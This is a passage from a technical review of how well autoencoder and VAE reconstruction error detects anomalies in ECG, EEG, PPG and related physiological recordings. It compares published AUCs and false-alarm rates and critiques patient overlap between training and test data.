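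AnoGAN's generator has an advantage here because it learns to produce normal signals from random codes and is never trained to copy its input. AnoGAN's search can still reach codes that were rare in training, where the generator's output may be less normal. Lüer and colleagues found that the distance the search travels through the latent space is also a sign of an abnormal input, which suggests logging the search path as well as the final error.

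## How well does reconstruction error separate abnormal ECGs from the rest?

How well reconstruction error separates abnormal ECGs depends on which recordings they are compared with. Most researchers train a network on healthy ECGs and check whether diseased ones get higher scores than healthy ones. On whole ten-second recordings, autoencoders and VAEs reach AUCs of roughly 0.70 to 0.88 on this task. Ibrahim and colleagues instead trained on healthy and diseased ECGs together, left out one group of diseases, and checked whether that group scored higher than everything else. Their autoencoder reached AUCs between 0.59 and 0.78. The diseases that are easy to detect also differ between the two tasks.

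### Healthy against diseased recordings

Atamny, Saguner and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Detection in ECG*, trained six models on healthy ECGs only. They used 5,699 PTB-XL recordings for training and 13,901 for testing. For the smaller CPSC 2018 collection the numbers were 700 and 1,083. Besides an autoencoder and a VAE, they tried a diffusion model, which adds noise to a recording and then removes it, and a "partial shift" VAE, which sees part of a recording and has to produce all of it. The four models that reconstruct the signal had these AUCs:

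| Model | PTB-XL, MAE | PTB-XL, MSE | CPSC, MAE | CPSC, MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.72 | – | 0.76 | – |
| VAE | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Diffusion model | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Partial shift VAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The other two models, a normalizing flow and a Gaussian mixture, estimate how probable a recording is given the training data, rather than reconstructing it. Their AUCs were between 0.69 and 0.73.

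The VAE did best, but the error measure mattered about as much as the model. Replacing MAE with MSE raised the VAE's AUC by 0.04 on PTB-XL and lowered it by 0.18 on CPSC. Atamny and colleagues don't explain the drop, but they used raw signals, so artifacts with large voltages may have dominated the squared errors. They remark that the diffusion model made the best reconstructions, but it detected disease less well than the VAE, presumably because it also reconstructed diseased recordings well.

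These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the exact figures are uncertain. The VAE's AUC on PTB-XL is 0.85 in the abstract, 0.88 in the results section and 0.85 in the conclusion. On CPSC it is 0.83, 0.84 and 0.88, respectively. Atamny and colleagues had not tuned their models, so the gap between the autoencoder and the VAE may not mean much. They also trained on lower-numbered recordings and tested on higher-numbered ones, which can put recordings from one patient in both sets. This probably made little difference on PTB-XL, because at least 84% of its patients have only one recording.

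*Multi-scale Cross-restoration Framework for Electrocardiogram Anomaly Detection* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives a second estimate for a plain reconstruction model. It used the same numbers of normal and abnormal PTB-XL recordings as Daci and colleagues later used. With all its added components switched off, the network reconstructed its input and used the squared error as its score. Its AUC was 0.704, with a spread of 0.003 over five training runs. This is close to the 0.72 of Atamny and colleagues' autoencoder, so an ordinary autoencoder seems to reach about 0.7 on whole PTB-XL recordings. The complete model, which hides parts of the ECG and restores them from their surroundings, reached 0.860.

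Jiang and colleagues also tested how much it helps to divide each error by the error that the network expects at that point, which Daci and colleagues left open. This weighting helped little. It raised the AUC from 0.704 to 0.728 when added to the plain model, with a spread of 0.020 between runs, and from 0.848 to 0.852 when added to a model that already had the masking and attention components.

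An overall AUC doesn't show the large differences between diseases. When Atamny and colleagues compared healthy recordings with one disease group at a time, their VAE's AUC with MAE was 0.89 for conduction disturbance, 0.80 for myocardial infarction, 0.79 for ST/T changes and 0.60 for hypertrophy. With MSE, the AUC for hypertrophy was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The good result for conduction disturbance makes sense because a widened QRS complex changes the signal where the voltage is highest.

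Hypertrophy leaves signs in an ECG that a network can find, but the VAE's reconstruction error mostly misses them. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers should evaluate ECG models, lists results on the same PTB-XL disease groups for models trained on diagnostic labels. The best AUCs were 0.896 for hypertrophy, 0.904 for conduction disturbance and 0.905 for infarction. Those models had to distinguish each disease from all other recordings, so the comparison with the VAE isn't exact, but they detected hypertrophy about as well as the other two.

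Keeping the errors separate instead of averaging them is one way to recover some of that information. In *Learning from VAE Errors to support ECG-based Differential Diagnosis of Myocardial Scar* (2026), researchers trained a VAE on 3,000 normal PTB-XL recordings and computed an error for each of the twelve leads. They then used the twelve errors as inputs to a classifier for diagnosing scars in the heart muscle. This requires labels again, because the classifier has to learn which pattern of errors goes with a scar.

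### Testing on another hospital's recordings

In *An Attention-Augmented VAE-BiLSTM Framework for Anomaly Detection in 12-Lead ECG Signals*, Garreta Basora and Mulayim trained a detector on about 8,900 normal recordings from PTB-XL and 92,000 from MIMIC-IV, a hospital archive. They tested it on more than 2,000 recordings from CPSC, each from a different patient. CPSC is a separate collection, so both the equipment and the patients were new to the detector.

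Each recording's score was the average score of its one-second windows, which overlapped by half. The best model, a VAE with recurrent layers and attention, had an AUC of 0.80. A convolutional autoencoder without these additions had 0.77, so they improved the AUC only slightly. At the chosen threshold, the best model flagged 85% of the abnormal recordings, and 75% of the recordings it flagged were abnormal. If half of the test recordings were abnormal, it must also have flagged 28% of the healthy ones.

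Garreta Basora and Mulayim also emphasize the area under the precision-recall curve, which was 0.81. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the area averages it over all levels of sensitivity. Unlike the AUC, this area depends on how common anomalies are. Random guessing gives an area equal to the share of abnormal recordings in the test set, which Garreta Basora and Mulayim don't state. An area of 0.81 would be excellent if a fifth of the recordings were abnormal, but barely better than guessing if four fifths were.

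Their comparison with earlier work also needs care. They list Atamny and colleagues' result on CPSC as 0.65, which is the VAE's AUC with MSE. With MAE, the same VAE had an AUC of 0.83, slightly higher than their own best model's, but it was trained on CPSC and tested on a different selection of CPSC recordings from theirs.

### A wearable ECG with twenty people

Kapsecker and Jonas (2025), in *Cross-device federated unsupervised learning for the detection of anomalies*, tried the method on recordings from a wearable single-lead monitor. They used federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and sends only the network's weights to a server, which averages them and sends them back. Twenty phones and tablets each held one person's recordings. After 250 rounds of training, they shared one small autoencoder with a 12-number code.

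Kapsecker and Jonas scored individual beats to detect two kinds of early beat. Premature ventricular contractions start in the ventricles and usually have a wide, misshapen QRS complex. Premature atrial contractions start in the atria and often have a normal-looking QRS complex. Together they made up 1.6% of the 3.7 million beats. The training data included them because the method was meant to work without labels.

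The study's best anomaly score added the reconstruction error to the distance between a beat's code and that person's average code. Its AUC was 0.816 with the shared network and rose to 0.888 after ten more training passes over each person's data. With one threshold for all twenty people, the personalized network detected 97% of the ventricular beats and 82% of the atrial ones. This difference is expected because the score depends mainly on beat shape.

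The system also flagged 20% of the other beats. Because abnormal beats were so rare, this produced 721,185 false alarms and about 51,500 correct ones, so only one alarm in fifteen was right. Kapsecker and Jonas suggest using the system as a first pass, with a more demanding algorithm to sort real anomalies from noisy healthy beats, which is the only way it could be used with so many false alarms.

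### Withholding a disease from training

A filter for a diagnostic classifier has to pass familiar diseases and stop unfamiliar ones. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, built four versions of this task from PTB-XL, each withholding one disease group: hypertrophy, conduction disturbance, ST/T change or myocardial infarction. The detectors had to score the withheld group higher than a mixture of healthy recordings and the three remaining disease groups. The study used PTB-XL's recommended split, which keeps each patient's recordings in the same subset. A separate test on BUT QDB measured how well the detectors found signals too noisy to use.

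To compare the methods fairly, they sampled 100 random network designs for each. They limited each design to 512,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so that it would fit on a microcontroller. The autoencoder designs had two to eight layers and codes of 12 to 1,024 numbers. They trained each design three times, and the best ones five times. Poor tuning therefore probably doesn't explain the autoencoder's results, at least among networks of this size.

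They compared the autoencoder and the VAE with four other detectors:

- Deep SVDD (Deep Support Vector Data Description) has no decoder. It learns to map the training recordings close to one fixed point and scores a new recording by its squared distance from that point.
- Masked reconstruction learns to restore time steps that random values have replaced. To score a recording, it hides each of the 512 time steps in turn and adds up the errors.
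- The normalizing flow scores a recording by how improbable it is.
- The diffusion model adds noise to a recording, removes it again and measures what has changed.

In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the comparison without the diffusion model, which needed more memory than their test board had. They added two methods that compute a score from the diagnostic classifier's predictions. MC-Dropout runs the classifier 10 to 30 times with randomly chosen units switched off, and a deep ensemble uses 3 to 10 separately trained classifiers. Both methods measure how much the predictions differ, and both need diagnostic labels for the known diseases.

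The table shows the best AUC for each method. The diffusion results are from 2025 and the rest from 2026.

| Method | Hypertrophy | Conduction disturbance | ST/T change | Infarction | Unusable noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| VAE | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
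| Normalizing flow | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| MC-Dropout | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 | – |

The autoencoder is as good as any other method at finding unusable noise, and it used less than 0.1 millijoules per recording. It is a weak choice for detecting diseases. Its AUC averaged 0.66 over the four diseases, against 0.72 for Deep SVDD and 0.73 for masked reconstruction. Deep SVDD beat it by 0.11 on conduction disturbance and by 0.08 on infarction. But masked reconstruction has to run its network 512 times per recording. At its best setting for hypertrophy, it used more than 800 millijoules, while the normalizing flow needed less than 5 for the same AUC.

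The VAE was within 0.01 of the autoencoder in every column. This makes it more likely that the VAE's large lead in Atamny and colleagues' comparison came from the particular untuned networks they used. But the two studies set different tasks, so the VAE may have a real advantage when the training data are all healthy.

The diffusion model's AUC for infarction was 0.52, barely better than chance. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that they added the wrong kind of noise. Most of an ECG's energy is in slow waves, which ordinary random noise may leave intact, allowing the anomaly to reappear in the reconstruction.

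No method detected every disease well, and the best AUC for infarction was only 0.71. MC-Dropout and the deep ensemble had the lowest AUCs on hypertrophy, which was the easiest disease for all the other methods, but the highest on ST/T changes. These two methods react when a recording makes the diagnosis uncertain, which is not the same as having an unusual waveform.

The autoencoder's results varied by less than 0.002 between training runs, but this understates the uncertainty in these numbers. Every run used the same patients, and the table shows only the designs that did best on the test data.

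Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, give a geometric reason why including some diseases in the training data could make an unfamiliar one harder to detect. A network that has learned to reproduce several groups may also reproduce mixtures of them that never occurred in training. For example, if signals in one group have the form (a, 0) and those in another have the form (0, b), a network trained on both may learn to reproduce every point in the plane perfectly, including (1, 1), which belongs to neither group. An unfamiliar heart disease might likewise get a low reconstruction error if its waveform combines features of two familiar ones. Yamaç and colleagues examined the effect with images of handwritten digits, so it remains a hypothesis for ECG diseases.

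### A filter in front of a classifier

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether filtering a diagnostic classifier's inputs with a detector improves the decisions of a complete monitoring system. They used Deep SVDD, not an autoencoder, because it balanced detection performance against the amount of computation required.

The test recordings came from PTB-XL, again with one disease group withheld from training. To imitate a wearable device, about 16.5% of the recordings had electrode-motion noise added, matching the share of unusable windows in the BUT QDB test set and the strength of the noise in those windows. A decision counted as correct if the system accepted a valid recording and got all four diagnostic labels right, or if it rejected a recording that was noisy or showed the withheld disease.

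In the 2025 experiment, the filter raised the share of correct decisions by up to 21.0 percentage points. The gain was largest when conduction disturbance was the withheld disease. In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues measured gains of 15.0 to 19.4 points with a small version of the classifier. With the filter, the system made the right decision on 62% to 65% of recordings and rejected 22% to 35%. Both sets of gains were measured at the threshold that worked best on the test data.

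Part of the gain comes from the scoring method. A classifier without a filter can't reject anything, so it gets every invalid recording wrong. About 12% of PTB-XL recordings show hypertrophy and 25% show infarction. With noise added to 16.5% of all recordings, roughly 27% of the total are invalid when hypertrophy is the withheld disease, and 37% when infarction is. However good its diagnoses are, the unfiltered classifier therefore can't score above about 73% in the hypertrophy test or 63% in the infarction test.

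Comparing the filter with other ways of rejecting recordings avoids this problem, and the differences are then small. MC-Dropout made correct decisions 60% to 63% of the time, and the deep ensemble 62% to 63%. The filter has a clearer advantage in energy use. On the microcontroller's ordinary processor, the filter and classifier together used 1.9 to 7.0 millijoules per recording, compared with 8.8 to 17.5 for the ensemble and 52.5 for MC-Dropout, which both have to run the classifier many times before they can reject a recording.

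Ibrahim and colleagues did not test an autoencoder as the filter, and they warn that the ranking of the detectors might change in a complete system. They also don't report how much of the gain came from rejecting noise and how much from rejecting unfamiliar diseases. An autoencoder might keep much of the gain from rejecting noise, since it was as good as Deep SVDD at finding unusable signals, but it would probably lose some of the gain from rejecting unfamiliar diseases. Rejected recordings still need attention, because rejecting a recording of an unfamiliar disease prevents a wrong diagnosis but leaves the patient undiagnosed.

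### Why hypertrophy goes from hardest to easiest

The two tasks rank the diseases very differently. The ranges in the table cover the results with MAE and MSE.

| Disease group | VAE, disease against healthy (Atamny and colleagues) | Autoencoder, withheld disease against the rest (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduction disturbance | 0.85–0.89 | 0.65 |
| ST/T change | 0.79–0.81 | 0.61 |
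| Myocardial infarction | 0.77–0.80 | 0.59 |
| Hypertrophy | 0.54–0.60 | 0.78 |

The studies certainly differ in two ways. Atamny and colleagues trained only on healthy recordings, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues also trained on three disease groups. Atamny and colleagues then tested whether diseased recordings scored higher than healthy ones, while Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether they scored higher than both healthy recordings and recordings of other diseases.

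Adding other diseases to the comparison group can lower the AUC considerably. Suppose that recordings with conduction disturbance have higher reconstruction error than healthy recordings in 89% of pairs, but higher error than recordings of other diseases in only 60%. If half of the comparison group is healthy, the AUC is the average of the two, about 0.75. Training on other diseases can lower it further, because the network learns to reproduce waveforms that the withheld disease shares with them. These two effects could explain why three of the four groups became harder to detect.

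These two differences don't explain why hypertrophy became easier to separate. If its reconstruction errors are barely higher than those of healthy recordings, it should be no easier to separate from a group that also includes other diseases. Training on those diseases can reduce their errors, but it is hard to see why it would reduce them below those of healthy recordings.

Scaling may be involved, because hypertrophy often produces unusually tall QRS complexes and the squared error grows with the square of the voltage. If a network misses the same fraction of every wave, a recording with 1.5 times the usual voltage gets 2.25 times the usual score. This effect occurs only if the preprocessing keeps differences in voltage between patients. Ibrahim and colleagues used z-scores (subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation) for PTB-XL and a separate method, "instance normalization",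 for BUT QDB. This suggests that the PTB-XL z-scores used the same mean and standard deviation for every patient, which would preserve the differences.

But Atamny and colleagues used raw signals, which also preserve voltage, and their VAE still missed hypertrophy. Perhaps baseline drift masked the effect, or the untuned VAE reproduced tall QRS complexes well. Neither group tested any of this, so the role of scaling is conjecture.

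Another possible explanation for the low AUCs for infarction and ST/T change is that the training data contain similar changes. Hypertrophy and conduction disturbance can also alter the ST segment and T wave, so the autoencoder may learn to reproduce such changes even when ST/T change is the withheld group. Ibrahim and colleagues presented this as the main cause in 2025. In 2026 they called it plausible but said they had not established which shared features remain in the training data or whether these explain the ranking.

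The caution seems right, because MC-Dropout reached 0.74 on ST/T changes, its best result for any disease, after training on recordings with the same overlaps. The overlap therefore can't have made the withheld recordings indistinguishable from the familiar ones, but it may still explain why a detector that uses only reconstruction error fails.

Researchers could separate these explanations with a fairly simple experiment. They would train the same autoencoder design twice, once on healthy recordings and once on healthy plus diseased ones, with the same preprocessing, and test each version against both comparison groups. Atamny and colleagues ran only the healthy-against-diseased test, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran only the withheld-disease test.

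### Why single beats give better results than whole recordings

The highest AUCs in the ECG literature come from detectors that score one beat at a time, but methods that do well on single beats tend to do worse on whole recordings. Jiang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.969 for their own method on MIT-BIH beats and 0.860 on PTB-XL recordings, and BeatGAN's AUC also drops. Of the seven detectors they list for both datasets, three did better on PTB-XL, all of them general time-series methods that did poorly on single beats.

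MIT-BIH and PTB-XL contain different kinds of anomalies. Many abnormal beats in MIT-BIH have a badly misshapen QRS complex, which produces a large error in a short window. PTB-XL includes old infarctions and mild ST changes that alter every beat a little. The type of anomaly matters even among single beats, as Kapsecker and Jonas's detector missed 3% of the ventricular beats but 18% of the atrial ones.

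Healthy signals also vary less in the beat-level tests. Aligning every beat on its R peak removes variation in timing, and the MIT-BIH beats that Jiang and colleagues used came from only 44 patients, while PTB-XL has 18,869 patients who differ in body build, age and electrode placement. A detector on PTB-XL has to accept far more kinds of healthy ECG, so it also accepts some diseased ones.

Simulated data can make a detector look even better. Garreta Basora and Mulayim cite a convolutional autoencoder by Lomoio and colleagues that had an AUC of 0.978 on simulated ECGs but 0.80 on CPSC.

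A detector that performs well on individual beats can also perform poorly on patients. Shan and colleagues reported a false alarm rate of about 5% on normal beats in MIT-BIH. At that rate, if errors were independent, 46% of healthy ten-second recordings would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹², assuming about twelve beats per recording). Real errors tend to cluster in particular people, so fewer recordings would be affected, but some healthy people would get alarms all day. Over 24 hours, or about 100,000 beats, a 5% rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms.

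### The same patients in training and test

Another weakness of beat-level tests is that randomly dividing the beats puts nearly every patient in both the training and test sets, because each person contributes thousands of beats. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) credits De Chazal and colleagues with showing that this overlap inflates results, often to nearly 100%, because the model memorizes features of individual patients. They proposed keeping each patient's beats in only one set.

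That work concerned classifiers trained with labels, but the problem also applies to reconstruction error. An autoencoder trained on someone's normal beats reconstructs that person's other normal beats unusually well. Those beats get lower error scores, so any abnormal beat from the same person stands out more than it would in someone absent from the training data.

Training on normal beats from the test patients can raise the AUC without making the detector any better at recognizing disease in a new patient. Suppose the network has never seen Anna or Ben. Anna's normal beats score 0.02 and her abnormal beats 0.04, while Ben's score 0.05 and 0.07. Each person's abnormal beats score higher than their own normal ones, but Anna's abnormal beats score lower than Ben's normal ones. With equal numbers of each kind of beat, the AUC is 0.75. If the network had instead trained on normal beats from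 both people, and this lowered their normal scores to 0.01 while leaving the abnormal scores unchanged, every abnormal beat would score higher than every normal one and the AUC would be 1.0.

Classifying heartbeats in MIT-BIH becomes hard when no patient appears in both the training and test data. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compares about twenty systems on such a split, including neural networks and general-purpose language models. The best macro-F1, which weights rare and common beat types equally, was 0.593 out of 1. The same system had a micro-F1 of 0.950, which counts every beat equally and so depends mostly on the normal ones. These supervised results can't be converted into an autoencoder's AUC, but they are a reason to doubt near-perfect figures on MIT-BIH from papers that don't say how they divided the patients.

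Jiang and colleagues describe their MIT-BIH split only in numbers of beats, and Shan and colleagues chose their beats at random. The problem is more obvious in the federated study, where Kapsecker and Jonas set aside one of each person's fifty segments as test data but computed their detection results on all the beats, most of which were training beats. With a separate threshold for each person, their counts of correct and incorrect decisions add up to 3,717,142, the total number of beats in the study.

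A watch that monitors one person for years can reasonably train on that person's heartbeats, and the rise in AUC from 0.816 to 0.888 suggests that this helps. Kapsecker and Jonas also found that the codes in their shared network grouped by person rather than by type of beat, so differences between people were larger than the differences they wanted to detect. To measure the benefit fairly, they would have had to personalize the network on a person's earlier recordings and test it on later ones. For a hospital screening new patients, only results on people absent from the training data are relevant.

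## Does it work on EEG and other physiological signals?

Reconstruction error detects seizures well in some EEG datasets and barely better than chance in others, sometimes with the same model. An EEG has no repeating beat with an R peak to align windows on, so two seizure-free windows from one person may differ at almost every sample. An autoencoder may therefore fail to reconstruct even normal activity. An earlier autoencoder by Cisotto, Zancanaro and colleagues, trained on squared error, recovered only the slow waves, and they found that *hvEEGNet* (2023) needed several design changes to avoid this.

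Deep sleep produces large, slow waves that would be a warning sign in an alert adult, so a network trained on waking EEG may flag healthy sleep. EEG also varies between people, and Tazaki, Furui and Akiyama (2025) note that many seizure detectors meant for new patients perform worse because they don't account for this. Detectors built for one patient avoid the problem but usually need recordings of that patient's seizures, while an autoencoder needs only the patient's seizure-free EEG.

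Artifacts are often larger than the signal of interest. A blink can produce more than 100 microvolts at the front of the head, well above the brain's usual activity. Cisotto and colleagues note that even recordings from healthy people are hard to certify as clean.

### Detecting seizures

Most seizure researchers who train autoencoders don't use the reconstruction error. Pollastro, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) reviewed earlier work in *SincVAE* and found that most studies pass the autoencoder's code to a classifier trained on labelled seizures. Stiehl, Weeger and colleagues (2025) also use an autoencoder to extract a compact code. They say that combining high sensitivity with few false alarms per hour is difficult for existing deep learning methods.

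*Autoencoding of long-term scalp electroencephalogram to detect epileptic seizure* (2019), an early study by Emami and colleagues, used reconstruction error to detect seizures as anomalies against interictal EEG, which is recorded between seizures. Sensitivity was 100% in 22 of 24 patients. However, the abstract gives no false alarm rate, and a detector that raised an alarm every second would also have 100% sensitivity. Cisotto and colleagues later cited the result as 100% accuracy, which is a stronger claim. According to the abstract, the autoencoder beat two commercial programs, BESA and Persyst, in half of the patients.

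In *Unsupervised Multivariate Time-Series Transformers for Seizure Identification on EEG*, Yıldız Potter, Zerveas and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder with attention layers on seizure-free windows. During training they hid random stretches of each channel and counted the error only on the hidden samples. The anomaly score was the mean absolute error over all channels. Hiding isolated samples instead of stretches lowered the AUC on CHB-MIT from 0.94 to 0.90, presumably because a single missing sample is easy to guess from its neighbours.

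The model's test recordings came from CHB-MIT, the Temple University corpus, and a University of Pennsylvania and Mayo Clinic collection made with electrodes inside the skull. The last two rows of the table show models that also learned from labelled seizures.

| Model | CHB-MIT | Pennsylvania and Mayo | Temple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer autoencoder | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| VAE | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
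| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Transformer, pre-trained and then given all labels | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The ranking of the two unsupervised models reverses on the Temple data. The transformer autoencoder falls close to chance, while the VAE, which did poorly on the other collections, has the best score in the column. Yıldız Potter and colleagues note that the Temple recordings come from patients with widely varying backgrounds, whereas the other collections cover only 24 and 8 patients. That could explain why the transformer got worse but not why the VAE got better. The VAE's training objective was designed to suppress artifacts, which may matter more in a hospital archive, but they did not test this.

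The way Yıldız Potter and colleagues divided their data probably raised the AUCs. They split the data by window, not by patient, into training (60%), validation (20%) and test (20%) sets, and consecutive windows overlapped by half. If the split was random, about 84% of seizure-free test windows (1 − 0.4²) shared samples with at least one training window. This overlap can lower the scores of normal windows without lowering those of seizures, as can including the same patients in the training and test data of ECG studies.

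Yıldız Potter and colleagues also show some of the model's mistakes on the Pennsylvania and Mayo data. The seizure-free windows it wrongly flagged had a wider voltage range than the seizures it missed, and some missed seizures had spikes much like those in ordinary EEG. They do not report the number of false alarms per hour.

### SincVAE and the difference between patients

SincVAE is a VAE whose first layer consists of band-pass filters, each of which lets through one range of frequencies. An ordinary convolutional filter that spans 71 samples has 71 values to learn. Here, training adjusts only the lower and upper limits of the range, f₁ and f₂, and a formula gives the filter's value at each sample n:

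g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

The idea is that the network finds the useful frequencies itself, so researchers don't have to choose them in advance.

Pollastro and colleagues first tested reconstruction error on a dataset from the University of Bonn, training on EEG from healthy volunteers and testing on EEG from the same volunteers and from seizures. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on seizure-free validation data. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.994 when the volunteers' eyes were open and 0.989 when they were closed. In the open-eyes test, the mean squared error averaged 43 on seizures and 0.21 on healthy EEG.

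These results are weak evidence of how well the model would monitor a patient. The healthy recordings come from the scalp and the seizure recordings from electrodes inside other people's skulls, so the model could succeed by recognizing the type of electrode. The dataset also excludes segments with visible artifacts. *MR-EEGWaveNet* (2025), a paper on supervised seizure detection, warns that testing on clean datasets that mix scalp and invasive recordings can make a detector look much better than it will be in practice.

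CHB-MIT is a harder test because the seizures and the normal EEG come from the same patients and the same kind of electrode. Pollastro and colleagues trained a separate SincVAE model for each of 24 subjects and scored the EEG second by second. F1 scores ranged from 0.055 to 0.975 across subjects. In seven subjects, the model flagged fewer than a quarter of the seizure seconds. In the worst case, it flagged 8% of seizure seconds and about 11% of seizure-free seconds, the latter calculated from the published precision.

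A plain VAE also flagged fewer than a quarter of the seizure seconds in the same seven subjects, so the new filters probably did not cause the low detection rate. Pollastro and colleagues suggest that the recording quality, preprocessing or network design could be responsible. Training a model on a patient's own EEG does not guarantee that it will detect that patient's seizures.

Even the good results include many false alarms. For subject 1, precision was 0.90 and sensitivity 0.94, but the test set contained 442 seizure seconds and only 600 seizure-free ones. About 46 of those 600 must have been false alarms, or 8%. At that rate, about 275 seconds would be flagged in an hour of seizure-free EEG. Merging neighbouring seconds would reduce the number of separate alarms, but Pollastro and colleagues don't report how many there would be per hour.

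The SincVAE paper also suggests that the model could give early warning of seizures, because it flagged some of the EEG just before them. The evidence is weak. A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of ordinary EEG, and in 11 of the 24 subjects SincVAE flagged less than 5% of the period before a seizure. In one subject the average was above 50%, but the share flagged varied greatly between recordings.

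### When the model reconstructs EEG almost perfectly

Cisotto and colleagues built hvEEGNet, a VAE with three latent spaces at different depths, to reconstruct EEG as accurately as possible. The deepest captures the rough shape of the signal, and the other two add detail. The shallowest comes directly after the first filtering layer, before the network shortens the signal, so the model has no tight bottleneck. They measured reconstruction error with dynamic time warping, which tolerates small shifts in time.

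Cisotto and colleagues used EEG recorded with 22 electrodes from nine healthy people as they imagined moving a hand, their feet or their tongue. They trained a model for each person on one session and tested it on a later one. The average test error was between 0.9 and 5.5 for seven people, but 15.7 for subject 5 and 60.8 for subject 2, although the models had reconstructed both people's training sessions well.

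The frequency content of the recordings explained the difference. Subject 2's test session had unusually high power above 50 Hz, probably from muscle activity. Subject 5's had strong 50 Hz mains interference, perhaps because someone had not applied the filter for it. The high errors therefore reflected a change in recording quality between sessions and don't show that the two subjects' brains were unusual. Cisotto and colleagues suggest that these faults may also explain why other researchers' classifiers did worst on the same two subjects.

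Better reconstruction made one of these faults easier to see. An earlier version of the model with a single latent space had an average error of 49.1 for subject 5 and 48.5 for subject 8, so the faulty session did not stand out. With hvEEGNet, the average errors were 15.7 and 5.5.

To find individual bad segments, Cisotto and colleagues described each four-second segment by its reconstruction error on each of 22 channels and flagged segments far from their nearest neighbours. They inspected the flagged segments by eye and thought these looked like muscle activity or blinks. But the number of flagged segments fluctuated once the models were well trained. When almost every error is small, a slight change can make an ordinary segment an outlier.

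This dataset contains no seizures or other signs of disease, so it can't be used to test whether hvEEGNet would reconstruct them with high error. A model that reconstructs such varied EEG so closely might reconstruct a seizure closely too.

### Using the error to find bad segments

Emami and his colleagues found a use for an autoencoder that reacts to artifacts as well as seizures. They combined it with a supervised classifier that had already been trained to recognize seizures in images of the EEG but raised too many false alarms.

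*Automatic seizure detection by convolutional neural network and autoencoder* (Emami, Kunii and colleagues, 2018) used 1,124 hours of EEG from 24 patients with 97 seizures. The researchers trained a seizure classifier twice, first with randomly selected seizure-free examples, then with a set in which half the seizure-free examples were segments that the autoencoder had reconstructed badly. The second set exposed the classifier to more artifacts and other abnormalities. The median false alarm rate fell from 0.17 to 0.13 per hour, while the median detection rate stayed at 100%. If every patient had a rate of 0.17 per hour, there would be about two false alarms for every real seizure.

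In *Convolutional neural network with autoencoder-assisted multiclass labelling for seizure detection* (2020), Takahashi, Emami and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each patient. They used its errors, together with experts' records of the seizures, to sort the training data into three classes: seizure, abnormal but not a seizure, and normal. The system raised an alarm only after enough consecutive seizure labels. When the classifier mislabelled an artifact as a seizure, it tended to label some of the neighbouring seconds "abnormal", which broke up the run before it triggered an alarm. The median false alarm rate fell to 0.034 per hour, or about one every 29 hours.

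That is a fifth of the original rate, and the classifier's second-by-second accuracy was about the same. The third label may help with unusual brain activity as well as artifacts. In *Deep Learning Approaches for Automated Seizure Detection*, most of the false alarms came from brief slow waves between or after seizures, which are abnormal but are not seizures.

These studies don't establish how well reconstruction error agrees with manual artifact marking. Takahashi and colleagues measured its effect on false alarms, and Cisotto and colleagues relied on their own inspection. A proper comparison would have several annotators mark the same segments, because experts disagree, as Yıldız Potter and colleagues note for seizure labels. A detector that agrees with an annotator on 80% of segments is performing poorly if two annotators agree on 95%, but about as well as one can expect if they agree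 on 80%.

### Pulse signals from wearables

Smartwatches measure the pulse with photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and records how the reflected light changes as blood flows through the vessels. The PPG signal repeats with every heartbeat, so it should suit reconstruction better than EEG, but movement disturbs it badly.

Ghorbani, Reinders and Tax (2023), in *Personalized Anomaly Detection in PPG Data using Representation Learning and Biometric Identification*, trained detectors on people who were sitting and tested whether walking counted as an anomaly. They used one dataset of 22 people and another of 14. One of their detectors used principal component analysis, which works like an autoencoder without nonlinear layers. It projects an input h onto a small set of directions W, projects it back, and takes the remaining error as the score:

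e(h) = ‖h − WWᵀh‖²

The researchers applied reconstruction error to the raw pulse signal and to 64 features from a neural network. The network had learned to tell original pulse signals from copies that ran backwards, upside down or both. A pulse wave rises faster than it falls, so the network had to learn the wave's shape to do this. For comparison, the researchers scored inputs by their probability under a normal distribution and by how few random splits were needed to isolate them from the rest.

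Detection improved when the detectors used the learned features instead of the raw signal, and improved again with a separate model for each person, reaching AUCs close to 1.0. The gain from personal models agrees with Kapsecker and Jonas's results on wearable ECGs. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that a model trained on one person's pulse detected strangers more easily than a model trained on a group's. With a broader training set, more kinds of signal resemble the training data, including signals from people who were not in it.

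Walking is a convenient anomaly because researchers can label it reliably, but it changes the heart rate and the contact between sensor and skin. A detector that separates walking from sitting may be detecting movement, and might miss an irregular heartbeat in someone sitting still.

### Electrograms from inside the heart

Before some operations for atrial fibrillation, doctors move a catheter around the left atrium to find damaged tissue that helps sustain the arrhythmia. The catheter records thousands of short signals, called electrograms, from the atrium's inner wall. A healthy electrogram has one peak followed by a single deflection. Over damaged tissue, the signal is often weaker, longer and split into several deflections (fractionation).

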